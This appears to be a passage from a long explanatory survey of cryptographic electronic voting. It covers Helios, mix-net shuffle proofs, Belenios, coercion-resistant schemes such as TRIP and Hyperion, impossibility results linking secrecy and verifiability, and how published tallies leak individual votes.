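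A live checker is awkward in an election. Other people can't be sure that the checker and the trustee didn't agree on the challenge beforehand, so every observer would have to ask their own questions. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way to do without the checker in 1986. The trustee feeds the values from step 1, along with the claim itself, into a hash function, and uses the output as the challenge. Changing any of these values produces a completely different challenge, so the trustee can't work backwards. Anyone can recompute the hash years later. (Early versions of Helios left the claim out of the hash, a mistake that a later section takes up.)

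To prove that a pair contains 0 or 1, Dan's device runs two proofs of this kind, one that the pair contains 0 and one that it contains 1. The rules require only that the two challenges add up to the output of the hash function. The device can therefore pick the challenge for the false claim in advance and fake that proof by working backwards. The hash then determines the other challenge, which the device can answer only if the other claim is true. An observer can't tell which proof is fake. If Dan encrypts 100, both claims are false, and the device can fake only one of the proofs.

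A Helios 2.0 ballot has one such proof for each option. Another proof, about the product of all the ballot's pairs for a question, shows that the voter ticked a permitted number of options. At Louvain, voters had to tick at least one option, and "blank vote" was one of the options, so nobody could leave a ballot blank by accident.

### What voters and observers check

Helios emails each voter a fingerprint, which the voter can compare with the entry beside their name on the bulletin board. Adida also expects auditors to download the board, publish their own copies and ask voters to check their fingerprints against those, so that voters don't have to rely on the Helios website.

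Observers can check the rest with public data alone. They check the proof on every ballot, multiply the ballots together, check each trustee's decryption proof and confirm the total. Verification software supplied by the people who run the election might be rigged, so Helios 2.0 came with a full specification that let outsiders write their own. Its built-in verifier ran in a browser and couldn't handle more than a few dozen votes, so Louvain wrote a faster one.

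### Shuffling the ballots

The other method is the mix-net, a chain of servers that Chaum proposed in a 1981 paper on anonymous communication. The sender wraps a message in layers of encryption, one for each server, which Ali and Murray compare to the layers of an onion. Each server removes its own layer, shuffles the whole batch of messages and passes it on.

Helios changes the ballots' appearance without removing any layers. Its server multiplies each ballot by an encryption of zero, and needs only the public key to do so. With 1 as the random number, an encryption of zero under the public key 8 is the pair 5 and 8. Multiplying Dan's encrypted ballot, 4 and 10, by this pair gives 20 and 11, which still decrypts to 1. The server uses a new random number for each ballot, then shuffles the ballots.

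One honest server is enough to hide who cast which ballot. Suppose three servers shuffle the four ballots in turn, and the operators of the first and third are corrupt and share everything they know. They can follow Dan's ballot until it enters the second server, and trace each ballot that leaves that server to the final list. But any of those four ballots is equally likely to be Dan's. The protection fails if enough trustees are corrupt, because they can decrypt the original ballots, which still have names attached.

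The original Helios had only one server, which also held the only decryption key, so voters had to trust it to keep their votes secret. Benaloh's design lets any interested party shuffle the ballots in turn, so a party that distrusts all the others can add its own shuffle. If someone's proof fails, the next party starts from the list as it was before that shuffle.

Each server has to prove that it didn't swap any ballots for its own. The original Helios adapted Benaloh's method:

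1. The server publishes its shuffled list.
2. It also publishes 80 "shadow" lists, each of which it makes by re-encrypting and shuffling the original ballots again.
3. Each shadow list receives a random challenge of 0 or 1.
4. If the challenge is 0, the server reveals how it got from the original ballots to the shadow list. If it is 1, the server reveals how to get from the shadow list to the shuffled list.

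As in Scantegrity II, the server never reveals both links, because that would expose the votes. If the server has replaced Dan's "yes" with a "no", a shadow list can match either the original ballots or the shuffled list, but not both. The server must then guess each challenge in advance, so its chance of passing all 80 is 2⁻⁸⁰, or about one in a million billion billion.

The chance must be this tiny because the challenges come from a hash of all the shadow lists. A corrupt server can keep making new shadow lists in private until the hash gives the challenges it prepared for. With 10 lists, that would take about a thousand attempts. Benaloh recommended about 100 lists. Zeus, an offshoot of Helios, uses 128 by default, according to the developer's notes for *helios server mixnet*, another offshoot.

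The method is slow. Adida timed an election with 500 voters and two questions on a rented server that cost $20 a month. Shuffling took a little over two minutes, but the proof took three hours and a complete audit took four.

### Faster ways to check a shuffle

Andrew Neff's *A Verifiable Secret Shuffle and its Application to E-Voting* (2001) replaces the shadow lists with algebra. The list 2, 5, 7 corresponds to the product $(x-2)(x-5)(x-7)$, which doesn't depend on the order of the numbers. If somebody changes the 5 to a 6, the product changes for almost every $x$. At $x = 10$, it falls from 120 to 96. So a challenge value of $x$, chosen after both lists are fixed, will almost certainly expose the change. The full proof is much more complicated because the server has to make this comparison on encrypted ballots. With $k$ ballots and $q$ possible challenges, the chance of cheating successfully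 is $k/q$. For a million ballots and a 256-bit $q$, that is about 10⁻⁷¹, far below 2⁻⁸⁰.

Lecture slides from the National Technical University of Athens (NTUA, 2025) outline a 2012 proof by Stephanie Bayer and Jens Groth. Each original ballot gets a random exponent, and the server commits to the same exponents in shuffled order. The server then raises each ballot to its exponent, multiplies the results within each set, and shows that the original and shuffled products contain the same value. If it had changed a ballot, the two values would almost certainly differ.

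Other methods are faster but accept a small risk of error. *Making Mix Nets Robust For Electronic Voting* introduced randomized partial checking, in which each server reveals about half of the links between its incoming and outgoing ballots, chosen at random. A server has a 50% chance of changing one ballot undetected, but only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing ten. To prevent anyone from tracing a ballot all the way through, each server can shuffle twice and, for each ballot between the two shuffles, reveal either where it came from or where it went. An honest server then hides each voter among about half of the ballots instead of all of them, which is plenty in a city election but may be too few in a small committee.

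In *Almost Entirely Correct Mixing With Applications To Voting*, Boneh and Golle propose a quick check for election night. The server that shuffles the ballots is given a random selection of its incoming ballots and must identify a set of outgoing ballots with the same product. Officials can announce the result at once and run a slower, complete proof later without shuffling again.

### Which method suits which election?

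| | Homomorphic tally | Mix-net |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the public sees | Only the totals | Every ballot, without names |
| What voters can submit | Choices that officials can count by adding | Anything, including rankings and written-in names |
| What needs a proof | Every ballot, and the decryption of the totals | Every shuffle, and the decryption of every ballot |

A homomorphic tally reveals less, but it works only if the result is a sum. It can support approval voting, where voters tick every candidate they find acceptable, because the count only adds up zeros and ones. Helios 2.0 could run such a vote by allowing more than one tick. Keeler and Smyth say that a homomorphic tally can't support ranked-choice or approval voting, but they are right only about methods that need each voter's whole ranking. The proofs are also a limitation. Bulens, Giry and Pereira, in *Running mixnet-based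 elections with Helios*, built a new mix-net version because the homomorphic one worked poorly with long lists of candidates and unusual rules for filling in ballots.

Mix-nets can reveal too much because they publish complete ballots. Ten candidates can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, so many of the rankings in a typical election will be unique. Someone who knows part of a voter's ranking might be able to work out the rest. Adida reduces this danger by shuffling each question separately, so nobody can see which answers came from the same voter. That doesn't help with a ranking, which has to be kept whole.

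Both methods also need many voters to protect privacy. If only two people vote, each can learn the other's vote by subtracting their own from the total or by removing their own from the shuffled ballots. A mediator between two companies would have the same problem, and its recommendation rule would seldom be a simple sum. Fully homomorphic encryption allows any calculation on encrypted data, but Keeler and Smyth think it requires too much computation for practical voting systems. Even with a faster version, the mediator would still have to deliver each recommendation only to the party it is meant for.

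### Ballots from people who never voted

All these proofs concern the ballots on the board, not who cast them. A Helios server checks the voters' passwords, so whoever controls it can cast valid ballots for people who didn't vote. Adida and colleagues rely on publishing the list of voters, hoping someone will notice the name of a person who didn't vote, but people who didn't care enough to vote have little reason to check the list.

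Louvain reduced the danger by making people register first. Of 25,000 people who could have voted, about 5,000 registered, so a corrupt server could have cast ballots in the names of roughly 1,000 absentees instead of 21,000. Those ballots could still have changed the result, because the leader missed winning outright by only two votes.

Belenios, a system based on Helios that launched in 2015, splits control over who can vote between a credential authority and the voting server. As Cortier, Gaudry and Glondu describe in *Features and usage of Belenios in 2022*, the authority sends each voter a secret code, the private credential, and gives the server only a list of the matching public credentials. The voter's browser uses the private credential to sign the encrypted ballot, and the voter logs in to the server with a one-time password. The server can't sign ballots because it lacks the private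 credentials, and the authority can't submit ballots because it lacks the passwords. Observers can check that every signature matches a public credential on the list.

A corrupt server and a corrupt credential authority could still add ballots by colluding. Voters also usually receive both their private credential and their password by email, so someone who can read a voter's email may be able to vote in their place.

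In *Belenios* (2019), Cortier, Gaudry and Glondu promised full verifiability even if the server is corrupt. By 2022 they had pointed out that a corrupt voting device could still encrypt the wrong candidate. They said they could easily add the Benaloh challenge but had held back because studies found that people struggle to use it properly.

Vote secrecy also depends on the credential authority. *Machine-checked proofs for electronic voting* (2018) used software to check the security arguments for Belenios and found that the earlier proofs on paper relied on an assumption they had missed, that the authority is honest. If it is dishonest, votes may not stay secret. For example, it could send working credentials to only one voter, whose vote would then be the whole result, though the other voters would probably complain.

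## How can a voter check a vote without being able to prove it to a buyer?

The protections described so far stop other people from learning a vote, but they do little to stop voters from revealing it on purpose. A voter who can prove their vote can sell it, and a bully can punish a voter who refuses to prove it.

In Helios, a voter can prove their vote by revealing the random number used to encrypt it. In the small example, the voter chose candidate 2 and the random number was 3. A buyer who learns the 3 can encrypt a vote for candidate 2 and get 10 and 12, the same pair listed beside the voter's name. Helios erases the number once the voter casts the ballot, but a voter with altered software can keep it. *Hyperion* (Damodaran, Rastikian and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats Helios as safe from vote selling only if the voting device doesn't leak the random number. *Coercion-Resistant Electronic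 Elections* (Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson, 2005) points out that a buyer can also encrypt a vote for their own candidate and pay the voter to post it.

### Receipts and orders

A voting system is receipt-free if voters can't prove to anyone else how they voted, even if they want to. In *Receipt-Free Secret-Ballot Elections*, Tuinstra and Benaloh (1994) observed that no earlier verifiable election protocol was receipt-free, and that the general protocols for computing a public result from private inputs had the same defect. A mediator built on one of these general protocols would let a party prove to an outsider what it had reported, which might help two parties enforce a side deal.

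Tuinstra and Benaloh presented what they believed was the first receipt-free protocol, but Hirt and Sako later showed in *Efficient Receipt-Free Voting Based on Homomorphic Encryption* that voters could get a receipt from it.

Juels and colleagues argued in 2005 that receipt-freeness isn't enough, because a coercer can give orders that need no receipt:

- Vote at random. In Hirt and Sako's scheme, voters point to a position on an encrypted list of candidates in a secret order. A coercer can tell everyone in a hostile district to point to the first position, which scatters their votes.
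- Don't vote. If the bulletin board shows who voted, the coercer can see who disobeyed.
- Hand over your voting key. The coercer can test the key against public records and then vote with it.

A coercion-resistant system lets people vote freely while they appear to obey such orders. Juels and colleagues define it through a game. A coin toss decides whether the voter obeys or cheats. An obedient voter gives the coercer the real key and doesn't vote. A cheating voter gives the coercer a fake key and secretly votes. The coercer may cast ballots with the key, sees the bulletin board and the result, and must guess which way the coin fell. The system is coercion-resistant if

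$$\left|\Pr[\text{correct guess}] - \Pr[\text{correct guess from the totals alone}]\right|$$

is negligibly small for every coercer with realistic computing power.

The second term is there because the totals in any system can reveal whether a voter obeyed a coercer. If a coercer knows that 100 other people will vote and the result shows 101 votes, the person told to stay at home must have voted. Coercion resistance therefore always depends on the coercer having some uncertainty about what everyone else will do.

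### Hiding the random number from the voter

Voters can't hand over a random number that they don't know. After a voter submits a ballot, a server can multiply it by an encryption of zero, as a mix-net does. Multiplying the voter's 10 and 12 by the earlier encryption of zero, 5 and 8, gives 4 and 4. This pair still contains a vote for candidate 2, but its random number is 3 + 1 = 4, and the voter knows only the 3. (Anyone could find the 1 by trial here, but not with numbers of realistic size.)

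The voter now has to make sure that the server didn't swap the vote. If the server publishes a proof that both pairs contain the same vote, the voter can sell the vote by showing a buyer that proof along with the 3. Cryptographers avoid this by having the server prove instead that either the two pairs contain the same vote or the prover knows this voter's private key. This convinces the voter, who has told nobody the key, but not the buyer, because the voter could have used the key to fake the proof. However, a buyer who sees the proof arrive from the server knows that the voter didn't fake it, so Hirt and Sako's own scheme assumes a secret channel from the authorities to each voter.

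*Audit-or-Cast*, the protocol in which several talliers blind each submission, hides the final random number in a similar way and also needs secure channels to the voter. Rojjha and colleagues define receipt-freeness against a coercer who first approaches the voter after voting and demands their secrets, so their proof doesn't cover orders given beforehand. More generally, re-randomizing a ballot doesn't protect a voter whose coercer forbids them to vote or takes their key.

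### Fake credentials

To deal with those orders, Juels and colleagues let voters lie about their keys:

1. A registrar gives each voter a secret credential and publishes an encrypted copy of it beside the voter's name.
2. The voter posts an encrypted vote together with a freshly encrypted copy of the credential, through a channel that hides who is posting.
3. After the polls close, the trustees shuffle the ballots and the registrar's list.
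4. They compare the encrypted credentials without decrypting them, and discard any ballot whose credential isn't on the list.
5. They decrypt the remaining votes.

A voter under pressure hands over a made-up credential. The coercer can vote with it and see the ballot on the board, but the trustees drop that ballot after the shuffle, when nobody can tell whose it was. The voter uses the real credential in private. The coercer still learns how many ballots the trustees dropped, so other people need to post some invalid ballots to keep that number from revealing that the credential was fake.

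The scheme assumes that the registrar is honest and that no coercer can watch registration or collect records of it later. Voters also need an anonymous channel, because a coercer who can see who is posting can forbid it. Counting is also slow. Merino, Colombo and colleagues estimate in *TRIP* (2025) that Civitas, a system built on this scheme, would need 1,768 years to count a million votes. Their own system, Votegral, takes about 25 hours.

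A more fundamental problem is that a dishonest registrar could keep the real credentials and give everyone fakes, and voters wouldn't notice because fakes are supposed to look real. Voters need proof that their credentials are real, but must not be able to pass that proof on.

### TRIP: proof that only works in the booth

TRIP, the registration part of Votegral, solves this with a printer and a pile of envelopes. Voters register in person, at most once every few elections. In a private booth, they find a touchscreen kiosk and envelopes that each carry a random code. To make a real credential:

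1. The voter scans a ticket from the check-in desk.
2. The kiosk prints a symbol and a first code on a paper receipt.
3. The voter picks any envelope with the same symbol and scans it.
4. The kiosk prints two more codes, which complete the receipt.

To make a fake credential, the voter scans an envelope first, and the kiosk then prints the whole receipt at once. Voters can make several fakes and use a pen to mark which credential is real.

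The steps form a zero-knowledge proof like the one that trustees give for a decryption. The first code is the kiosk's opening value, the envelope supplies the challenge, and the last codes contain the answer. If the kiosk prints its opening value before it reads the envelope, it can answer only if the credential is real, but if it reads the envelope first, it can work backwards and fake the proof. Both receipts pass the same checks later, so they differ only in the order of the steps, which only the voter saw.

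A coercer could try to reveal that order by telling the voter to calculate the choice of envelope from the first code. Juels and colleagues broke an earlier scheme in much the same way, by dictating the challenge. TRIP relies on hardly anyone being able to do such calculations in their head, and its designers set aside the exceptions, whom they call "Ramanujan voters".

Only coerced voters have to trust the kiosk, because it could reveal to the coercer which credential is real. They also need a booth without phones or cameras, and later a device that the coercer doesn't control, such as a friend's.

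*E-Vote Your Conscience* (Merino, Azhir and colleagues, 2024) tested the design on 150 people recruited in a Boston park and randomly assigned to five groups of 30. One group saw only real credentials, and the other four also learned about fakes. Two of those four used a dishonest kiosk, which asked for the envelope first and so produced a fake credential instead of the real one.

83% of participants registered and voted with the right credential without help. Of the 120 who learned about fake credentials, 96% understood their purpose, and 53% said they would make some in a real election. During the study, 92 people made at least one, and nine of them then failed to vote with their real credential. One had thrown it away. The other eight had marked their credentials clearly but still used the wrong one, for reasons the researchers couldn't establish, though some may have treated the facilitator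 as the coercer. All this happened within about half an hour, whereas real voters would have to remember their marks at least until they got home. A voter who makes this mistake loses their vote without finding out, because any warning from the system would also reach a coercer.

Three of the 30 people who faced a dishonest kiosk without a specific warning reported it to the facilitator. In the group whose training video explained how to spot a hacked kiosk, about 14 of 30 did. Merino and colleagues calculate that at the 10% rate, a dishonest kiosk would have less than a 1% chance of tricking 50 voters without a report. But that rate comes from only three reports. The true rate could plausibly be as low as 2%, and then the kiosk would go unreported more than a third of the time. A voter who complains also has no evidence, because the receipt looks the same whichever way the kiosk made it.

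### Voting again

Estonia lets people vote online more than once and counts only the last vote, so a coerced voter can vote as ordered and vote again later. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026), a proposal for elections in which people can delegate their votes, offers a proof that revoting makes receipts useless, because the coercer can check the contents of the first ballot but not of the next one. However, the proof compares two voters who both submit a second ballot. It doesn't cover a coercer who orders the voter to submit nothing more, and who can see on the public ledger whether they obeyed.

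Re-voting therefore has to be deniable. *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* (Qiao, Arapinis and Zacharias, 2026) reviews DeVoS, a system that divides the voting period into rounds. In each round, a trusted party re-encrypts the ballot of everyone who didn't vote, so observers can't tell a new vote from an old one.

DeVoS still relies on voters having a private moment after the coercer's last visit. A coercer can prevent this by staying until the polls close, or by keeping the voter's phone or identity card. That would be hard for strangers to do on a large scale, but not for a husband or a parent. In the Boston study, 26% of participants had experienced coercion or vote buying or knew someone who had, and they named family members more often than any other source.

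Loki, a system from 2024, tries to protect voters who could vote privately before the coercer arrived. It uses the voter's own voting history as a password. Each voter has a public row of encrypted ballots, some cast by the voter and some dummies added by a trusted server. With every ballot, the voter sends the server an encrypted list of the positions of the ballots they cast freely. If the list is right, the server accepts the new ballot. A voter who is being coerced gives a wrong list, and the server then adds a fresh encryption of their last free vote, which counts instead.

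Qiao and colleagues show that a coercer can guess the right list. In Estonia's 2021 local elections, about 95% of online voters voted only once. If Loki's voters did the same and its server imitated their voting pattern, as its designers recommend, a row would hold fewer than three ballots about 84% of the time. A coercer with time to cast three ballots would then succeed at least 80% of the time. The server would add the coercer's ballot to the voter's history, so the voter would no longer know their password. A coercer can also order someone not to vote and check whether they obeyed. The server posts at least one dummy for everyone, so a row with a single ballot shows that the voter cast none.

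Changing the details of Loki would not be enough to prevent coercion. Suppose the voter and the authorities share no secret at the start, and the last valid ballot counts. If someone who knows nothing about a voter's earlier ballots can override them, the coercer can vote last. If not, the coercer can vote first and lock the voter out. Qiao and colleagues prove that this dilemma applies to any system that judges each voter's ballots by that voter's own record. They believe this includes every known design. Such systems need either a guaranteed private moment at the end or a secret agreed beforehand.

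Their repaired version gives each voter a random credential at registration, and the server fills every row at every time step. Voters under pressure hand over a fake credential. This brings back the assumption that nobody taps the registration, and voters must also trust a server that reads their credentials. In return, the count is much faster than in the only version of Juels and colleagues' scheme that Qiao and colleagues consider secure. (The original leaks information when people vote more than once.)

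### Finding the vote in the final count

Most voters would probably rather see their own vote in the result than check an encrypted ballot. Publishing votes beside pseudonyms makes this possible, but it also lets a coercer demand a voter's pseudonym, as an earlier section explained. *Selene* (Ryan, Roenne and Iovino, 2015) publishes votes beside tracking numbers, which voters learn only after the results are out. A coerced voter can then find a number beside the coercer's candidate and claim it as their own. This fails if the coercer says the number is his, or if another victim has already claimed it.

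Hyperion does away with the tracking numbers. In the small arithmetic used earlier, it works like this:

1. The voter's device picks a secret key, say 3, and posts the remainder of 5³, which is 10, with the encrypted ballot.
2. After the polls close, the authorities pick a secret number for this voter, say 4, and raise the 10 to that power, which leaves 18. They encrypt the 18 and shuffle it together with the encrypted vote.
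3. They decrypt the shuffled list and publish it. The voter's row now shows the vote in plain text beside the number 18.
4. After a delay, they privately send the voter the remainder of 5⁴, which is 4. The device raises it to the power of the secret key, gets 18 and finds the row.

Suppose the voter chose Ada, but a coercer demanded a vote for Ben. The voter picks someone else's vote for Ben, which is listed beside a 7. Using the secret key, the device works out that 14³ also leaves 7, and the voter tells the coercer that the authorities sent 14. The coercer can check the arithmetic and even demand the secret key, but can't tell from the numbers who produced the 14. With numbers of realistic size, this forgery is infeasible without the voter's key, so the authorities can't use it to point the voter to the wrong row.

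The coercer must not see the real message arrive, and somebody else must have voted for Ben. Damodaran and colleagues also concede that Hyperion protects voters mainly after the count. A coercer who holds a voter's signing key can still vote in that voter's place, and a voter can still sell the random number used to encrypt their ballot. Damodaran and colleagues suggest adding re-randomized ballots or fake credentials for stronger protection. The Royal College of Nursing in Britain has tried Selene in its elections. In studies, some people disliked seeing their vote in public beside a tracking number. Damodaran and colleagues expect voters to be more comfortable with Hyperion, but haven't tested this.

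### When the vote itself is the receipt

The content of a vote can also identify the voter. Suppose voters in an election rank all ten candidates, and a buyer wants Ada to win. The buyer tells each seller to rank Ada first and gives each a different, unusual order for the other nine. Nine candidates can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so the buyer won't run out. Even if officials shuffle the ballots before publishing every ranking, the buyer can pay the sellers whose orders appear.

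Neither re-randomizing ballots nor giving out fake credentials prevents this. A seller who gives the buyer a fake credential gets caught, because the trustees drop the ballot and its pattern never appears in the count. Juels and colleagues leave write-in votes out of their model because a coercer could mount the same attack by making each voter write in a different random string. Qiao and colleagues note that a coercer can also test a surrendered credential with an ordinary ballot, by voting for a candidate whom nobody else supports and then checking whether that candidate received any votes.

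Officials can prevent the ranking attack by publishing only totals, unless the voting method needs each voter's whole ranking. A mediator that published detailed reports without names would be open to the same attack, since several pages of text have far more room for a hidden pattern than a ranking of ten candidates.

### Is imperfect protection good enough?

Gat (2026), in *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting*, accepts weaker protection against coercion so that voters can check the system without any software. A lottery machine in the polling booth draws a number as the voter's pseudonym. The printed receipt shows this number beside the chosen candidate and other people's pseudonyms beside the rest, so a coercer who sees the receipt can't tell which vote is the voter's. Officials later publish every pseudonym with its vote, so voters can check their own. However, voters see their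 pseudonym before choosing, so a coercer can order them to vote for Ada if the number is even and for Ben if it is odd. If those are the only two candidates, a voter who disobeys has about a 50% chance of getting a receipt with an odd number beside Ada and an even one beside Ben, which shows that they disobeyed.

Gat defends the compromise by arguing that large vote-buying operations become public knowledge, so the authorities can respond, if necessary by going back to manual voting. Gat also argues that perfect protection doesn't exist, because people can fill in postal ballots in front of others or film themselves in the booth. A former Israeli minister posted a video of her husband voting, which she said she had required him to film. Ryan and colleagues defend Selene more mildly, arguing that its clearer checks outweigh the remaining threat in many settings.

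A buyer may not care about publicity if nobody can identify or reach them. Merino and colleagues cite a foreign power's recent large-scale attempt to buy votes in Moldova, and warn of "dark DAOs", anonymous organisations that are run by blockchain software and could pay for votes across borders. Such software could check a Helios voter's random number and pay within seconds. Even if officials noticed the scheme, they wouldn't know which votes it had bought.

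This reply is strongest for online voting, where a receipt is a small file that a program can check. Gat's system keeps the polling booth and the paper ballot, which makes mass buying harder. Strong protection can also make people lose their votes by mistake. If this happened to nearly one in ten people with fake credentials, as it did in Boston, the defence could easily cause more lost votes than the coercion it was meant to stop.

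## Can secrecy and checkability both be complete?

Every defence against vote buyers described so far needs something that mathematics alone can't supply, such as a booth without cameras or a channel that nobody can tap. Chevallier-Mames, Fouque and colleagues, in *On Some Incompatible Properties of Voting Schemes*, explain why. They study elections in which officials count the votes for each candidate, anyone can check who voted, and every message between voters and officials is public. In such an election, a count that anyone can check rules out both receipt-freeness and unconditional privacy. Unconditional privacy means that even an attacker with unlimited computing power learns nothing from the bulletin board beyond what the totals reveal. If $v$ stands for the votes, $B$ for the board and $T$ for the totals, the probabilities of the possible votes must satisfy

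$$D(v \mid T, B) = D(v \mid T),$$

exactly or with a negligible difference.

### Why the properties conflict

In the earlier election, Ann, Cara and Dan voted yes and Bob voted no. Suppose an attacker copies the board and deletes Dan's ballot. The shorter board is the one officials would have had if Dan had not voted, so exactly one total can pass its public check. With unlimited computing power, the attacker can find that total. In the small arithmetic, the three remaining pairs multiply to 9 and 6, which decrypt to a total of 2. The full board gave 3, so the attacker learns that Dan voted yes.

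With ElGamal, this attacker could have decrypted Dan's ballot, but the argument also covers systems in which no key decrypts an individual ballot. It fails only if the rules require every registered voter to vote, because the shorter board is then invalid. Chevallier-Mames and colleagues don't know whether any system could use this exception, and in a public election one person could block the result by not voting. A mediator that waits until every party has reported would fall under the exception, so the proof neither rules out nor establishes unconditional privacy there.

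Without private channels, a voter's entry on the board depends only on the voter's identity, vote, secret random numbers and public data. The public check lets each entry match only one vote. Voters can therefore use their random numbers as a receipt, revealing them to prove how they voted, as the Helios voter did with the 3.

Working systems either offer weaker guarantees or drop one of the conditions. Helios offers weaker guarantees on both counts, since its encryption holds only against limited computing power and voters can keep their random numbers. Hirt and Sako rely on a secret channel to each voter for receipt-freeness, while Civitas relies on unwatched registration and anonymous posting. Belenios puts credentials on the board instead of names, which protects votes from anyone who later breaks the encryption only if the credential authority never reveals which credential belongs to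 which voter. Chevallier-Mames and colleagues consider private channels unrealistic in practice. That is fair for voting from home, but a polling booth is a private channel, and TRIP uses one.

### Secrecy also needs checks

Even if secrecy and checks conflict, an election can't have secrecy without checks. Cortier and Lallemand (2018) prove this in *Voting*, and report that France required only secrecy of its electronic elections.

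Suppose 100 people send encrypted votes to a server that doesn't publish the ballots or have the decryption key. The server keeps Alice's ballot and replaces the other 99 with 60 encrypted votes for yes and 39 for no. The trustees honestly decrypt the total and announce 61 yes and 39 no. The server now knows that Alice voted yes, although nobody has broken the encryption and the result looks plausible.

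Replacing 99 ballots is drastic, but the server may need to replace far fewer, because elections are often counted in small groups, some with only about 20 voters. If the ballots were on a public board and each voter had a 5% chance of checking, replacing 99 ballots would go undetected less than 1% of the time, while replacing 19 would go undetected 38% of the time. Checking her own ballot doesn't protect Alice's secrecy, which depends on whether other voters check theirs.

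Cortier and Lallemand prove a more general theorem, that ballot secrecy requires the result to include every honest vote. Under the usual definition of ballot secrecy, an observer can't tell whether Alice and Bob have swapped votes. If an attacker can make the count ignore Alice's vote, the result shows Bob's vote and so reveals whether they swapped. Changing Alice's vote must therefore change the result by exactly that vote. They then replace the honest votes with blank ones, one at a time. Each replacement removes exactly one vote from the result, so the original result must have contained every honest vote.

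The proof assumes that voters don't use anonymous channels and that officials can count ballots in separate batches and combine the results. It shows only that honest votes must count. A system could still keep votes secret while officials add ballots for people who never voted.

The two theorems are compatible because the first concerns attackers with unlimited computing power and the second concerns attackers who can't break the encryption. A system with unconditional privacy would also be secret against the weaker attackers, so by the second theorem it would have to count every honest vote. But an attacker with unlimited computing power could then repeat the count without Alice's ballot. So where all messages are public, leaving out the checks doesn't give a system unconditional privacy.

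### When the bulletin board is malicious

Most earlier proofs of ballot secrecy did not cover the attack on Alice because they assumed every honest ballot reached the count unchanged. *Fifty Shades of Ballot Privacy*, by Cortier, Lallemand and Warinschi, drops that assumption and lets an attacker control the board, although all voters must still see the same board. Its definition specifies what the attacker can do to the ballots, such as deleting or reordering them. A system is then secret if the attacker learns no more than the result would reveal after those changes.

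For Helios, the answer depends on whether people vote and check their ballots. If everyone does both, the attacker controls only the votes of dishonest voters. If some people don't vote, a corrupt server can also cast ballots for them. If some people vote but don't check, which is the most common case, the server can replace their ballots too, and so learn more about the remaining votes. In Civitas, the server can delete unchecked ballots but can't replace them, because it lacks the voters' credentials.

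Checks on the board don't stop every attack. Peter Roenne found one on Helios that works even if nobody can remove anything from the board. Suppose Alice votes yes, Bob votes no, and the attacker is the third voter. The attacker intercepts Alice's encrypted ballot before it reaches the server. Alice thinks something went wrong and votes again. The attacker then casts her first ballot as their own. The result is two yes votes and one no, and since Alice's vote was counted twice, the attacker can infer that she voted yes. A rule against duplicate ballots doesn't help, because her second ballot uses a new random number and so looks different from the first. Cortier and colleagues write that to detect the attack, every voter would have to keep a record of all their ballots, including those that never arrived.

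### What the result gives away

Even an honest count reveals something about the votes. A unanimous result reveals all of them, and Grontas (2023) points out in *E-Voting Privacy* that if all voters but one agree, the dissenter knows how everyone else voted. Such results are rare in a national election but common on a committee.

Weighted votes reveal much more. Suppose three shareholders have 3.5, 2 and 1 votes, and the result is 4.5 for yes and 2 for no. The holder of 3.5 can't have voted no, since no got only 2. That leaves 1 vote for yes and 2 for no, so the holder of 2 voted no and the holder of 1 voted yes. If no voter's weight is large enough to rule out one side, a computer can search for the combination of weights that adds up to each total.

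Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2025), in *B-Privacy*, tried both methods on 3,844 past votes in 31 decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members vote with the digital tokens they own. The individual votes were public, so the researchers could check their results. From the totals and the weights alone, they identified at least one person's vote in 81% of cases and everyone's vote in 29%. With 45 or fewer voters, they recovered every vote 90% of the time. Token holdings can run to 18 decimal places, so different combinations of them rarely add up to the same total.

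Chevallier-Mames and colleagues consider a company board vote in which a shareholder with 40% of the votes is tempted to buy the missing 10%. They conclude that board votes need receipt-freeness more than unconditional privacy, since the result often reveals how the large shareholders voted anyway. But if the totals also reveal how the small shareholders voted, the buyer can check their votes without a receipt.

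### Measuring secrecy by the price of a bribe

Breckenridge and colleagues measure this kind of leakage in money. In their model, a briber who wants a yes result promises each voter a bribe and says which published results will trigger the payment. A publication method's B-privacy is the smallest total of bribes that gives the briber a chosen chance of success. The model assumes voters have no other way to prove how they voted.

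Let $U$ be what a no result is worth to a voter, $\Delta$ the amount by which their vote changes the chance of a no result, and $b$ the bribe. Let $\alpha$ be the amount by which voting yes raises their chance of being paid. The voter takes the bribe if

$$U \le \frac{\alpha b}{\Delta}.$$

Suppose a "no" result is worth $1,000 to a voter whose vote has a 1% chance of deciding the outcome. If votes are public, the briber can pay exactly those who obey, so $\alpha$ is 1 and a bribe of $10 is enough. If officials publish only the winner, the briber can only make payment conditional on "yes" winning. The voter's choice changes the chance of payment by just 1%, so the bribe has to be $1,000. If officials publish exact totals, the required bribe falls in between, but a voter with a unique weight may be almost as cheap to bribe as one who votes in public.

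Breckenridge and colleagues propose adding random noise to the totals, and correcting them if the noise would change the winner. In votes where at least five people would have had to switch sides to change the outcome, noise made bribery about 4.1 times as expensive on average as exact totals did. In most real DAO votes, a few large holders dominate, and noise helps much less. These estimates are for yes-or-no votes and are based on a handful of plausible bribery strategies.

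Noise also makes the count harder to check, because observers can no longer compare the published total with the ballots. Officials would have to prove that they drew the noise fairly, just as the mediator in Chicken must prove that its draw was fair.

### Publishing only the winner

*Verifiable tally-hiding remote electronic voting* (2023) points out that almost all verifiable voting systems publish the full totals. A tally-hiding system publishes only what the election has to decide, such as the winner. The trustees combine the encrypted ballots as in a homomorphic tally but don't decrypt the totals. They jointly compute which encrypted total is larger, reveal only that answer, and publish a zero-knowledge proof that it is correct. Voters can still look up their ballots, and anyone can check the proof.

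Revealing only the winner requires more computation than adding up votes, and it withholds information the public may want. Breckenridge and colleagues reject winner-only results for DAOs because members need to know the margin and turnout to trust the outcome. A narrow defeat, unlike a heavy one, may also justify a recount or another attempt next year.

Tally hiding doesn't protect Alice from the corrupt server either. The server can replace the other 99 ballots with 50 votes for no and 49 for yes. The result is then a win for no if Alice voted no, or a tie if she voted yes. This result reveals her vote to the server without showing any totals, so tally hiding needs the same checks on individual ballots as an ordinary count.

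### Keeping votes secret after the encryption fails

Anyone can copy the encrypted ballots from a public board and wait for better computers or new mathematics that could break the encryption. Haines, Mosaheb and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, warn that a later regime could punish people for votes they cast decades earlier, and that voters who fear this may not vote freely now. Everlasting privacy means votes stay secret even if someone later breaks the encryption.

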